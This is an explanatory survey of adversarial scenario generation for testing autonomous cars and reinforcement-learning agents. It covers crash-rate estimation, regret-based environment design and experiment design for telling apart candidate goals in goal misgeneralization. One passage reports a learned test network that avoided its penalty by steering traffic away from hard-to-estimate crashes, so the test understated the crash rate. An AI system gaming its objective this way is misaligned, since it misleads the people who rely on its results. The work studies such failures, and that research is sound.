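The simplest way to exclude impossible scenarios is to restrict how the other road users can move. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Representation of Scenario Difficulty for Autonomous Driving*, trained an adversary car to cut in front of the car under test along smooth polynomial curves, so it cannot jump sideways or change speed instantly. The adversary's position, speed and acceleration at the start of the maneuver, and target values for the end, determine the curve. The restriction also shortens training, because the adversary doesn't have to learn that driving away from the car under test is pointless.

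Cars don't follow smooth curves when they skid, burst a tire or have a driver who jerks the wheel, so a search restricted to smooth curves cannot find the crashes these events cause. Coarser limits exclude more crashes. In the highway simulation that the University of Michigan built from recorded driving, described below, other cars can brake at no more than 4 m/s², while Corso and colleagues took 6.9 m/s² as hard braking. A car that follows too closely might cope with the gentler braking and pass the test, then hit the car in front when that car makes an emergency stop.

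### Testing whether a crash was avoidable

In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) use a fixed rule to judge whether a collision was avoidable. They call it avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds before the collision, the car had at least 5 m of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. They calculate the stopping distance as v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 m, or about 15 m at 30 miles per hour. They chose these numbers without an outside standard, and describe the result as weak evidence that a crash exposes a correctable fault.

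The rule is easy to satisfy, because a single good moment is enough, even one before anything had gone wrong. If another car swerves into the lane half a second before impact, the crash can count as avoidable because the road ahead may have been clear a second earlier.

A different rule can err the other way, by excluding avoidable collisions. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) counts a collision as avoidable if the camera and the laser scanner both detected the other road user in at least 90% of the last 60 frames (2.7 of the last three seconds), and excludes all other collisions from its analysis. If detection depends on the car's own software, the analysis would exclude a crash in which the car overlooked a cyclist in plain view, even though the car was at fault.

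Researchers can test more directly whether a crash was avoidable by rerunning the last seconds before it in a simulator with a different driver. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to a car crossing an intersection with two other cars, which were controlled by policies trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers compared 50 policies chosen for their variety with 50 that drove alike. They ran each policy from 300 starting arrangements, for a total of 15,000 runs per set in each of two traffic scenes.

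After each collision, they rewound the simulation by two seconds, a figure based on human reaction time, and tried up to two alternatives:

- They searched for better settings of the same planner, the software that decides how the car moves. In up to 100 attempts they varied three parameters, one that governs braking and two that set the widest and narrowest angle in which the car watches for others.
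- If no setting avoided the collision, they handed the car to a separate safe policy. It drew 30 random actions at each step and picked the one with the lowest estimated chance of a crash, assuming that the car drove at random afterwards.

They did not simply brake as hard as possible, because stopping suddenly may cause a rear-end crash. The other cars chose their actions afresh in each rerun, so they could react to the car's new actions.

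| Scene | Other drivers | Collisions | Avoided with other settings | Avoided only by the safe policy | Not avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns across | Varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car crosses from the side | Varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

The reruns avoided 377 of the 511 collisions, and changing the settings was enough for 241 of those. Varied drivers exposed more avoidable collisions in both scenes, but in the crossing scene they also produced 80 collisions that neither alternative avoided. In some of these, another car had left its course and driven straight at the car under test.

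One avoidable collision revealed a defect in the planner of the car under test. The car in front stopped suddenly while turning a corner. The car under test braked, then sped up again and hit it, because its planner monitored too narrow an angle. A wider angle should have prevented the crash, though Nishiyama and colleagues warn that it could change how the car behaves in other situations.

A rerun that avoids the collision proves that it was avoidable, at least in the simulator. If the rerun still ends in a collision, a better driver might have escaped, because the test tried only 100 settings and one safe policy. The car under test had a top speed of 2 m/s and could slow by 1 m/s², so it could always stop within the two-second rewind. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 6.5 m/s² needs 4.6 seconds to stop, so on a highway a two-second rewind would dismiss as unavoidable many crashes that a driver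 could have prevented by slowing down earlier.

In the mouse example, the avoidability test would discard the maze where the cheese is sealed behind walls but keep both the open maze and the tangled one, because a better mouse could solve them. The test removes levels that no policy could solve, but it doesn't show whether skill or goal caused a failure in the others. Regret, which later became a common search target, uses the same comparison to measure how much worse the agent does than a better policy.

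### Traffic modeled on recorded driving

Testers need a probability model of traffic to judge how likely a scenario is. Koren and colleagues assumed a normal distribution for pedestrians' movements and sensor errors, but a crash that is likely under an assumed distribution may still be rare on real roads. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) uses a model derived from recordings made by instrumented cars around Ann Arbor, Michigan. The researchers kept only highway driving at 20 to 40 m/s on dry roads in daylight, which left more than 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes.

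The model gives each car 33 possible maneuvers: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s². The probability of each maneuver is how often recorded drivers chose it at similar speeds and with similar gaps around them. Every simulated car draws a maneuver from these probabilities once a second. Over about 20,000 km of simulated driving, the distributions of speeds and gaps closely matched those in the recordings.

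Testing a car in this traffic is slow, because crashes are as rare as on a real highway. Feng and colleagues sped it up by letting one nearby car behave dangerously at selected moments while the rest drove naturally. For each maneuver u that a nearby car could make, they calculated its criticality

V(u) = P(u) × P(crash | u)

where P(u) is the natural probability of the maneuver and P(crash | u) is the chance that it leads to a crash with the car under test. They then added up V(u) over all of each car's maneuvers to get a total C. If at least one total exceeded a threshold, the car with the highest total drew its next maneuver from a modified distribution:

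q(u) = εP(u) + (1 − ε)V(u)/C

Here ε, between 0 and 1, sets how much natural behavior remains in the mixture. To recover the true crash rate, they multiplied each crash by P(u)/q(u) for every modified maneuver in the run. Uesato and colleagues had applied the same kind of weighting to an episode's starting conditions rather than to decisions made during it.

Suppose a driver in the next lane cuts in at one in 1,000 opportunities, one cut-in in ten causes a crash, and the driver's other maneuvers are all harmless. The natural crash rate is then one in 10,000. With ε at 0.5, the driver cuts in about half the time, so about one run in 20 ends in a crash. Weighting each crash by about 0.002 brings the estimate back to one in 10,000.

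The tester cannot look inside the car under test, so P(crash | u) comes from a stand-in for the car, built from standard models of car-following and lane-changing. The stand-in may be wrong, but as long as ε is above zero, every maneuver that recorded drivers made keeps some chance of occurring. The test's estimate therefore remains correct on average, and a poor stand-in only makes the test slower.

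Modifying just one car at a time also limits the variance of the weighted estimate, which grows exponentially with the number of altered variables if testers change the probabilities of every car at every step. Crashes seldom require many cars. In 2018, about 91.5% of deaths in US motor vehicle crashes came from crashes involving only one or two vehicles. In the simulations, Feng and colleagues changed less than 2% of the maneuvers made near the car under test.

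The researchers tested two simulated cars, one that followed fixed driving rules and one trained by reinforcement learning. Estimating the crash rate to a set precision took about 87,000 runs of 400 m for the first car instead of 44 million, or about 500 times fewer. For the second, it took about 23,000 runs instead of 141 million, or about 6,000 times fewer. When the researchers repeated the tests ten times at each of three values of ε, the average speed-up ranged from about 240 to 390 times for the first car and from 15,000 to 62,000 times for the second.

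#### What the recordings leave out

Feng and colleagues describe a maneuver with a recorded frequency of zero as impossible, which conflates likelihood with physical possibility. A driver can go the wrong way down a highway, but if the recordings contain no such case, its probability is zero and no choice of ε will restore it. The data also omit rain and darkness. Recorded traffic therefore has the same drawback as a model fitted to the mouse's training mazes.

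Keeping traffic likely also does not make crashes avoidable. The simulated crashes include some in which another vehicle rear-ends the car under test. These belong in an estimate of the overall crash rate, but an engineer looking for defects would have to filter them out.

### Learning when to interfere, and a test on real tracks

In 2023, the same group (Feng, Sun and colleagues) replaced the fixed mixing rule with a neural network. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* trained the network to choose, at each critical moment, how probable the dangerous maneuver should be. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this kind of task because almost nothing that happens in traffic affects whether there is a crash, so the researchers deleted the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the rest. In a preliminary experiment that trained the eight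 surrounding cars to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. Training on all the data made no progress, while training on the remaining 0.7% produced a policy that raised the crash rate.

Rare crashes with very large weights make the estimate erratic, so the network is penalized for each crash, and the penalty grows with the crash's weight. This should teach the network to produce crashes with small weights, but it can also avoid the penalty by steering traffic away from the crashes that are hard to estimate. When the researchers let the network collect its own training data, the test understated the crash rate. They solved the problem by collecting the data with a fixed policy that made the dangerous maneuver 1% of the time.

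On a simulated two-lane highway, the new method needed about 91,000 runs instead of 190 million, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. The speed-up ranged from about 940 to 2,300 times across longer drives and a three-lane road, and was about 2,400 times at a simulated German roundabout.

The researchers then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a 4 km highway loop and an urban test track in Michigan. The surrounding traffic existed only in a simulator, which sent the virtual cars' positions to the real one by radio. Estimating the crash rate to the required precision took 156 runs on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. With natural traffic, it would have taken more than 20 million runs on each.

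Those figures are limited evidence about real roads. Even with its speed-up, the full traffic model would have required about 10,000 laps, too many for a university group, so the researchers used a simplified one. Because the car received the positions of other vehicles by radio, the runs tested its planning and control but not its ability to see other cars. The experiment measured a crash rate on the track but did not check whether the real car repeated particular crashes from the simulator. It is still unknown how many simulated failures come from the simulator itself.

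### Searching without a traffic model

Some testers have no usable probabilities for the scenarios they generate. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023), the search controls the eight cars nearest to a trained highway-driving agent. Each car has five possible maneuvers, which makes 390,625 combinations at every step, and each car's actions affect the others. Du and Driggs-Campbell rewarded the search for reaching dangerous states instead of using likelihood.

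They first used the trained driver's own estimates, calling a state critical if its best action was much better than the average one. This helped only slightly. When a crash is imminent, every action may look equally bad, so this measure misses the most dangerous states. They then had people label states as dangerous or safe and trained a network to predict the labels. Where the network was unsure, the reward relied more on the distance to the car ahead. In one of two starting arrangements, the median share of time steps that broke the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules rose from 21% with the distance measure alone to 32%. However, because the labels measure danger, a search that follows them may miss crashes that begin in traffic that looks safe.

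Other generators learn normal behavior from data and then search within it for difficult scenarios. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024) combined patterns from recorded human driving with reinforcement learning to make scenarios both realistic and hard. *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2024) describes NeuralNDE, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to generate traffic that is statistically close to real traffic.

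Xu and colleagues relied on the general knowledge of a language model. Their program keeps a database of scenarios, gives one to the model along with earlier test results, and prompts it for a harder version. It gives priority to starting scenarios in which a small random change makes a large difference to the agent's reward. The model supplies plausible ideas but handles numbers poorly, often giving 50 where 51.7 is needed, so the program switches between the model and small random changes depending on how promising the scenario looks. It scores the results for variety and for how close they bring the agent to failure. Neither score measures plausibility, so any plausibility comes from the model and the limits of the environment.

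Ghazal and colleagues restricted the scenarios a language model can write. Each scenario gives every other car a list of speeds and positions on a grid of eight positions around the car under test. A small language model writes the scenarios in batches of ten, and a validator discards malformed ones and adjusts speeds outside 0 to 60 miles per hour. When the crash rate and the time to a crash stop improving, a stronger model reads the recent results and suggests a new strategy.

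In a simulated highway setting, 91% of the scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79% for a genetic algorithm using the same grid and 64% for a language model without feedback. By the researchers' rule, 60% of the collisions were avoidable, the highest share among the three methods. That figure averages 40% in one setup and 80% in the other. The setups controlled the speed of the car under test differently, and the stopping distance in the rule grows with the square of that speed, so the measure may partly reflect how fast the car was going.

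The method produced about 136 collisions per simulated hour. According to the figure Feng and colleagues used in 2021, human drivers on US highways average about 479,000 miles between crashes, or roughly 8,000 hours at 60 miles per hour. The grid does not indicate how likely each scenario is in real driving, so a tester cannot weight these collisions to estimate a crash rate or tell common hazards from ones that drivers will never meet.

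## Regret as the search target, 2020 to 2024

Nishiyama and colleagues searched for crashes first and then checked whether they were avoidable. A search can instead build this check into its score, so that a level ranks highly only if some other policy would do much better there than the agent does. The gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own is the agent's regret in that level. Researchers first used regret in level generation to find levels that an agent could learn from during training, not to find out what goal it had learned.

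### Why a search for low return builds impossible levels

In minimax training, an adversary picks the environments where the agent's return is lowest. In a maze, it can seal the goal behind walls, which gives every policy a return of 0, the lowest possible. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the common failing of minimax training. The paper also shows it on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by letting an adversary apply forces to its joints. The force limit rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the minimax adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there.

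Regret removes the incentive to build such levels. For a policy π in a level θ, it is

regret(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return and the maximum runs over all policies π′. Suppose the best possible return in an open maze is 1 and the mouse gets 0.4. Its regret is 0.6. In a maze with the cheese sealed off, the best return is 0 and the mouse gets 0, so its regret is 0. A search for low return prefers the sealed maze, while a search for high regret prefers the open one. The same subtraction would have discounted the barren world that Everett and colleagues' search produced.

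### PAIRED

The best possible return is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimated it with a second agent. They called the method PAIRED and used it for unsupervised environment design, a form of training in which the developer specifies only what can vary, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm chooses the levels. PAIRED trains three neural networks: an adversary that builds levels, a protagonist, which is the agent the developer wants to train, and an antagonist, which provides the comparison. Each round has four steps:

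1. The adversary builds a maze on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. It places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks of wall.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

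The adversary gets no reward for a sealed maze, where both agents score 0, or for a maze that both agents solve equally well. It is rewarded only for mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't.

Among mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist fails, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest. The reward for reaching the goal at step M of a possible T was 1 − 0.9 × M/T. With a limit of 250 steps, the antagonist gets about 0.96 for a maze it solves in 10 steps and 0.46 for one it solves in 150. If the protagonist fails both mazes, the short one has about twice the regret. Once the protagonist has learned to solve the short mazes, the adversary can get reward only from harder ones, so difficulty rises with the protagonist's skill.

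#### What the theory promises

Dennis and colleagues analyzed PAIRED at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own policy. They also assumed that the adversary and antagonist jointly play a best response to the protagonist. The two then act as a single player whose gain is exactly the protagonist's loss. The theory of zero-sum games implies that the protagonist then follows a minimax-regret policy, which minimizes the largest value of regret(π; θ) over all levels.

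A policy that minimizes the largest regret can be a better choice than one that maximizes the lowest return. In one of the paper's examples, a score of 75 or more counts as success. Policy A scores 0 in both of two levels, and policy B scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. Maximizing the lowest return selects A, which never succeeds. Minimax regret selects B, because B's largest regret is 1, while A has a regret of 100 in the level that B solves.

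Average return can mislead too. Suppose one policy scores 75 in all five levels, and five others each score 0 in a different level and 100 in the other four. The specialists average 80, so choosing by average return selects one of them. But their worst regret is 100, compared with 25 for the policy that always succeeds. Dennis and colleagues proved more generally that if successes and failures are clearly separated in reward, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then every minimax-regret policy does too.

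These results describe the equilibrium and do not show that training reaches it. Without assuming that the adversary and antagonist coordinate, Dennis and colleagues proved only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

#### The maze experiment

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with minimax training and with domain randomization, which places everything at random. They tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes that none of the agents had seen, with five training runs per method and ten attempts per run.

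| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED clearly did best, but it still failed most of the time, and with five training runs the percentages are rough.

In one failed variant, the researchers let the adversary fill the grid square by square, choosing wall, goal, agent or nothing each time. This allowed more kinds of maze, but the longest routes that the agents learned to solve averaged about 2 squares instead of about 15. The researchers suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, so regret is 0 almost everywhere and gives the adversary no information about how to change the mazes. Falsification tools avoid such plateaus by using the robustness score.

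### Replaying and editing levels

An adversary that learns by trial and error adapts slowly to an agent that keeps changing. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) removes the adversary. It builds on prioritized level replay, a method that draws levels at random, keeps a list of those with the highest scores, and returns to them in training. In the paper's robust version, the algorithm decides at random at the start of each episode whether to explore or replay. If it explores, it draws a new level, runs the agent in it without training it, estimates the regret, and stores the level if the estimate is high enough. If it replays, it picks a stored level, trains the agent on it, and updates the estimate.

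Jiang and colleagues discard the experience from new levels because, they argue, training on random levels pulls the agent toward policies that do well in unstructured levels at the expense of its worst cases. They proved that, at equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret can exceed the lowest achievable worst-case regret by at most 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p), where returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺ and p is the share of training on high-regret levels. With returns between 0 and 1 and half of the training on random levels, this limit is 1, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1 anyway. If the agent trains only on stored levels, the excess is zero.

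The robust version beat the ordinary one on mazes and on 20 car-racing tracks copied from Formula One circuits, although it learned from only half as much data in the racing experiments. Both versions also solved more test mazes after 250 million steps than PAIRED had after 3 billion. Random search with a good filter therefore produced better training levels than a trained adversary, at least in level spaces of this size.

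A random generator rarely produces a long, winding maze, especially on a large grid. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* by building on levels already found. Their method, ACCEL, replays a high-regret level, makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing a block or moving the goal, and runs the agent in the result without training on it. If the new level has high estimated regret, ACCEL adds it to the list. In the maze experiments, ACCEL started from empty rooms and, after many rounds of editing, produced long mazes that a random generator would almost never create.

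ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time on mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than any in training, compared with 25% for agents trained with robust prioritized level replay. All other methods failed on these mazes. In a simulated two-legged walking task on rough ground, ACCEL's agents reached close to 75% of the best return, almost three times as much as the replay method's agents.

ACCEL assumes that regret changes smoothly, so that a small edit to a high-regret level usually produces another high-regret level. This isn't always true, because one extra block can seal off the goal and drop regret from its highest value to zero. But small edits can also reveal when an agent is following a fixed habit. Parker-Holder and colleagues show three descendants of a single maze that look alike from the starting point but require the agent to go a different way in each, so an agent with a fixed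 habit will fail at least one of them.

### Estimating regret without the best return

Each of these methods needs a stand-in for the best possible return, and its choice of levels is only as good as that stand-in.

PAIRED uses the antagonist to estimate regret. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can go wrong in a car-racing game. The antagonist got ahead early, and the adversary learned to earn regret from easy tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The tracks became simpler while the protagonist stopped improving. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive around a plain round track. In mazes, the adversary settled on a narrow range of designs too early.

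Mediratta and colleagues gave all three networks a bonus for varied choices and made the protagonist partly imitate the antagonist. After training with 25 blocks per maze, the average success rate on 12 test mazes rose from 24% to 59%, close to the 64% that robust prioritized level replay achieved. Imitation without the bonus lowered the success rate to 18%.

The estimated regret can also be too low. If the antagonist has the same weakness as the protagonist, both fail the same level and the estimate is 0, even if a better policy would solve the level easily.

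#### Estimates from the agent's own record

Prioritized level replay and ACCEL have no antagonist. They rely on the critic's predictions of future reward. At each step, the critic's error is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where V(sₜ) is its prediction in state sₜ and rₜ is the reward at that step. The error is positive when things turn out better than predicted. The positive value loss sums the later errors at each step, replaces negative sums with zero, and averages the result over the episode:

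(1/T) Σₜ max(0, Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of errors further in the future. If γ and λ are both 1, the inner sum is the return from step t onward minus the critic's prediction. If the critic predicted 0.5, a return of 1 scores 0.5 and a return of 0 scores 0. The estimate counts only returns above the prediction, but on a hard level the agent is more likely to fall below it.

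Jiang and colleagues also used an estimate called Maximum Monte Carlo, which takes the highest return the agent has ever had in the level as the best possible return:

(1/T) Σₜ (Rₘₐₓ − V(sₜ))

This score depends less on the agent's current behavior. But if the agent has never solved the level, its best return there, Rₘₐₓ, is 0 and the score is zero or negative, whether the level is impossible or the agent just keeps failing to find the solution.

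#### What the estimates track

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested both estimates in a simulated robot navigation task. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those a trained agent never solved to those it always solved. They compared each level's score with the agent's success rate p and with what they call learnability, p(1 − p), which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability but varied so much that it also gave high scores to levels the agent had mastered.

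The contents of the stored lists, averaged over training, are stronger evidence:

| Method | Estimate | Mean success rate on stored levels | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritized level replay | Positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| Prioritized level replay | Maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL | Positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL | Maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 0.01 |
| Rutherford and colleagues' method | Learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

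The methods meant to find an agent's weaknesses were mostly storing levels it could already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic is the cause. The robot sees only its immediate surroundings, so the critic has trouble predicting how an episode will end, and noise in its predictions becomes noise in the scores.

Regret worked well as a score when it could be calculated. The best possible success rate on a solvable level is 1, so regret there is 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate. Agents trained with this score on only solvable levels did as well as those trained on learnability. Without that restriction, the score favored impossible levels and training went badly. Using 1 − p as regret therefore requires checking that each level is solvable, for example by searching for a path to the goal.

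They also changed how to test the result. They drew 10,000 random solvable levels, ran each agent ten times on every one, and then reran it on the levels where it did worst to get the final figure. The rerun is needed because an agent that solves every level 90% of the time will by chance fail at least four of ten attempts on about 130 of the 10,000 levels, and those levels would otherwise look like weaknesses.

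#### Later estimates

In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) split regret into an error in the estimated value, a gap in immediate reward and a gap in future value, and argue that the positive value loss covers only the error. They trained a network to predict what the agent would see next and added its average error to the score. After the same number of training updates, their agents' average success rate on test mazes was 22% higher, in relative terms, than that of ACCEL's agents. Part of the gain comes from a second change, which favors levels that also help the agent on other levels. Prediction error can overestimate regret because it will be high in any strange or random level, even one where the agent could not have done better.

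Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, turned the positive value loss around and scored disappointments. Their reasoning starts with a level where nothing is random and a critic whose predictions are exact. At any point on its path, the agent's reward so far plus the critic's prediction is a return it could really get, by repeating its steps to that point and carrying on as usual. The highest such total along the path is therefore a lower limit on the best possible return, and

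regret ≥ maxₜ (reward up to step t + γᵗV(sₜ)) − V(s₀)

In practice they average a version of this quantity over the whole episode. This average outperformed the older estimates, particularly in large mazes where a few levels contain a locked door and the agent must first find a key.

In practice, a critic may overestimate the agent's chances in an impossible level and give that level a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for every level that the agent has never solved. This excludes impossible levels, but also solvable levels that the agent has always failed.

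### Regret that no policy can remove

Even exact regret can favor levels from which the agent can learn nothing. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal in either the left or the right arm and no clue about which. The reward is 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one, so an agent, which can only guess, averages 0. The best policy for each maze goes straight to the correct arm and gets 1, so the agent's regret is 1. In the ordinary mazes of the same experiment, the reward is at most 0.9, and so is the regret. An adversary that maximizes regret will therefore keep choosing T-mazes, and the agent will rarely practice the mazes it could learn to solve.

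In an experiment by Beukman and colleagues, robust prioritized level replay trained almost entirely on T-mazes, even though it was given the exact regret, and its agents did poorly on ordinary mazes. In a game with 64 levers, one of them correct, the agent could see which lever was correct in some levels but not in others, where the rewards were ten times larger. Training concentrated on the levels where the correct lever was hidden, in which no agent can do better than a one-in-64 guess, and the agent never learned to pull the correct lever when it could see it.

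Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, works in rounds. It first trains the agent on the levels with the highest regret. It then holds the agent's behavior fixed in every situation that can occur in those levels, and searches for the highest regret among levels that the agent can tell apart from them. Each round keeps the worst-case guarantee and can only improve performance on the other levels. Agents trained with ReMiDi always found the visible lever. The method requires knowing which situations can occur in which levels, which is easy in a small game and hard elsewhere. Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to show the problem ReMiDi addresses, and they note that it had caused little trouble in earlier benchmarks, partly because those used imprecise estimates of regret.

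This kind of regret is a false alarm for someone testing an agent, because an agent that guesses wrong in the T-maze has neither a wrong goal nor a missing skill. PAIRED's estimate can still include this regret because it uses the antagonist's best attempt. One lucky guess in several attempts gives the antagonist a return of 1, while an equally good protagonist averages 0. A fair comparison gives the reference policy the same observations as the agent and averages its returns across attempts.

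### The same adversary with a frozen agent

PAIRED becomes a test if the protagonist stops learning. The adversary and the antagonist keep training, and they look for levels where the protagonist does much worse than it could have. Freezing the protagonist removes one cause of instability, and a strong antagonist is now purely an advantage. The tester can also run the protagonist many times in each level to average out chance.

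The agent no longer needs to be able to learn from the levels. A corner-seeking mouse that never finds the moved cheese has a success rate and a learnability of 0 in that maze, so a search for learnable levels would miss the clearest evidence of the mouse's goal. Estimates based on the agent's own record would miss it too. With γ and λ at 1, the positive value loss is zero because the mouse never gets more reward than its critic predicted, and Maximum Monte Carlo is zero or below because the mouse has never earned any reward there. Mead and colleagues' score could detect the missing reward at the empty corner if the mouse's critic had learned to expect it, but their rule for unsolved levels would then set the score to zero.

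During training, the adversary has to keep changing its mazes because the protagonist learns to solve them. A frozen agent doesn't learn, so the adversary can keep returning to the same weakness, as adaptive stress testing did with its pedestrian crashes. Storing a list of levels, as ACCEL does, helps only if something keeps the levels different from one another.

A test based on regret still needs a reward function that is correct in levels unlike those used for training. If the designers had written "reach the corner" as the reward because the cheese was always there during training, the corner-seeking mouse would have no regret in any maze.

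The test also needs a reference for the best achievable return. In a small maze, a shortest-path program can compute it exactly. In a more complicated environment, the tester has to train or choose a reference policy, as later work on finished game-playing agents does. If an antagonist trains only on mazes with the cheese in the corner, it may run to the corner too, and the estimated regret will be 0 in the mazes that matter, where the cheese is somewhere else. It has to train on mazes where the cheese's position varies, as it did in the later experiments that applied regret to goal misgeneralization.

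Like the avoidability test, even regret measured against an exact reference doesn't show why the agent fell short. Rewarding speed steers the search toward mazes with short routes, where a mouse is less likely to fail because it got lost, but a mouse with poor eyesight would fail there too.

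## Choosing environments that tell reward functions apart, 1965 to 2026

Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the intended goal, so a high value doesn't show what else the agent might be pursuing. To investigate this, a tester can write down several candidate reward functions and look for an environment in which they predict different behavior. Statisticians worked on the same problem in the 1960s, to help scientists who had two or more equations for one process decide what to measure next.

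### Experiments for rival equations

*Robust discrimination designs* (Wiens, 2009) compares two curves that rise steeply and then level off, f₁(x) = 1 − e^(−x) and f₀(x) = ax/(b + x). The second comes closest to the first when a = 1.22 and b = 0.91, and the two then differ by less than 0.05 everywhere between x = 0.1 and x = 5. Measuring at x = 1 would hardly help to choose between them, because they predict 0.632 and 0.639. At x = 0.3 they predict 0.259 and 0.302, the widest gap in the range.

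In 1965, Hunter and Reiner proposed a procedure based on this gap. The scientist fits both curves to the measurements so far, takes the next measurement at the x that maximizes

[f₁(x) − f₀(x)]²

and then fits the curves again. Even the best x may need many measurements. Wiens considers a test that wrongly rejects f₀ 10% of the time. When f₁ is true, 20 measurements at x = 0.3 let the test detect this 73% of the time if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 14% of the time if it is 1.

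Box and Hill's method of 1967 handles any number of equations. It gives each equation i a probability pᵢ of being the true one and measures the remaining uncertainty by the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Entropy is highest when all the equations are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The best experiment is the one that lowers entropy most on average. This expected drop is hard to calculate, as Sidik (1972), in *Kullback-Leibler Information Function and the Sequential Selection of Experiments*, explains, so Box and Hill maximized an upper limit on it:

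Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ I(i, j)

Here I(i, j) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average weight of evidence a result gives for equation i over equation j when i is true. With two equations and normal noise of variance σ², the sum is p₀p₁[f₁(x) − f₀(x)]²/σ², which is largest at the x that Hunter and Reiner would choose.

With more than two equations, the experiment with the highest upper limit may not be the best one. Suppose three equations are equally likely. In experiment A, equations 2 and 3 make the same prediction, and equation 1's prediction is ten standard deviations away. In experiment B, the three predictions are spaced four standard deviations apart. The upper limit is about 22 for A and 11 for B, but A can never separate equations 2 and 3, while B would usually identify the true equation.

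Both procedures can also be fooled by a rival that adapts. In the example, a and b can take other values, so if all the measurements are at x = 0.3, f₀ can simply shift to pass through that point. Atkinson and Fedorov's criterion of 1975, known as T-optimality, allows for this. It takes f₁ as the true curve and looks for a design ξ, which sets the share of measurements at each x, that maximizes

min over a, b of Σₓ ξ(x)[f₁(x) − f₀(x; a, b)]²

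Taking the minimum over the rival model's parameters gives the rival its best possible fit to the chosen points, so a design scores well only if no version of the rival can explain the results. The same applies to goals. In CoinRun, moving the coin still left both "run to the right" and "run to the end wall" as possible explanations of the agent's behavior.

Wiens warns that all these methods assume one of the listed equations is correct. In his own designs, he allows each true curve to deviate slightly from its equation and spreads the measurements over several nearby points. In one case, this protection lowered the chance of detecting f₁ from 73% to 54% at the smaller noise level, under the least favorable deviation he allowed.

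### Information gain about a goal

Box and Hill's entropy criterion carries over to goals if the equations become goal hypotheses and the measurement becomes a run of the agent. Let P(R) be the tester's belief about the reward function R, and let τ be the run that the agent makes in level θ. The information gain of the level is

IG(θ) = H[P(R)] − E_τ H[P(R | τ, θ)]

where H is entropy and the average covers all the runs the tester thinks possible. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) uses an equivalent form, which for runs reads

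IG(θ) = H[τ | θ] − E_R H[τ | θ, R]

This is the tester's uncertainty about what the agent will do, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the tester knew the goal.

Suppose the mouse's goal is equally likely to be reaching the cheese or reaching the corner, and that the mouse follows its goal 90% of the time. Suppose also that in the sealed maze, a mouse looking for cheese wanders into the corner a quarter of the time.

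| Maze | Uncertainty about the run (bits) | Uncertainty if the goal were known (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Cheese in the open, away from the corner | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| So tangled that either mouse ends up anywhere | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese sealed behind walls | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

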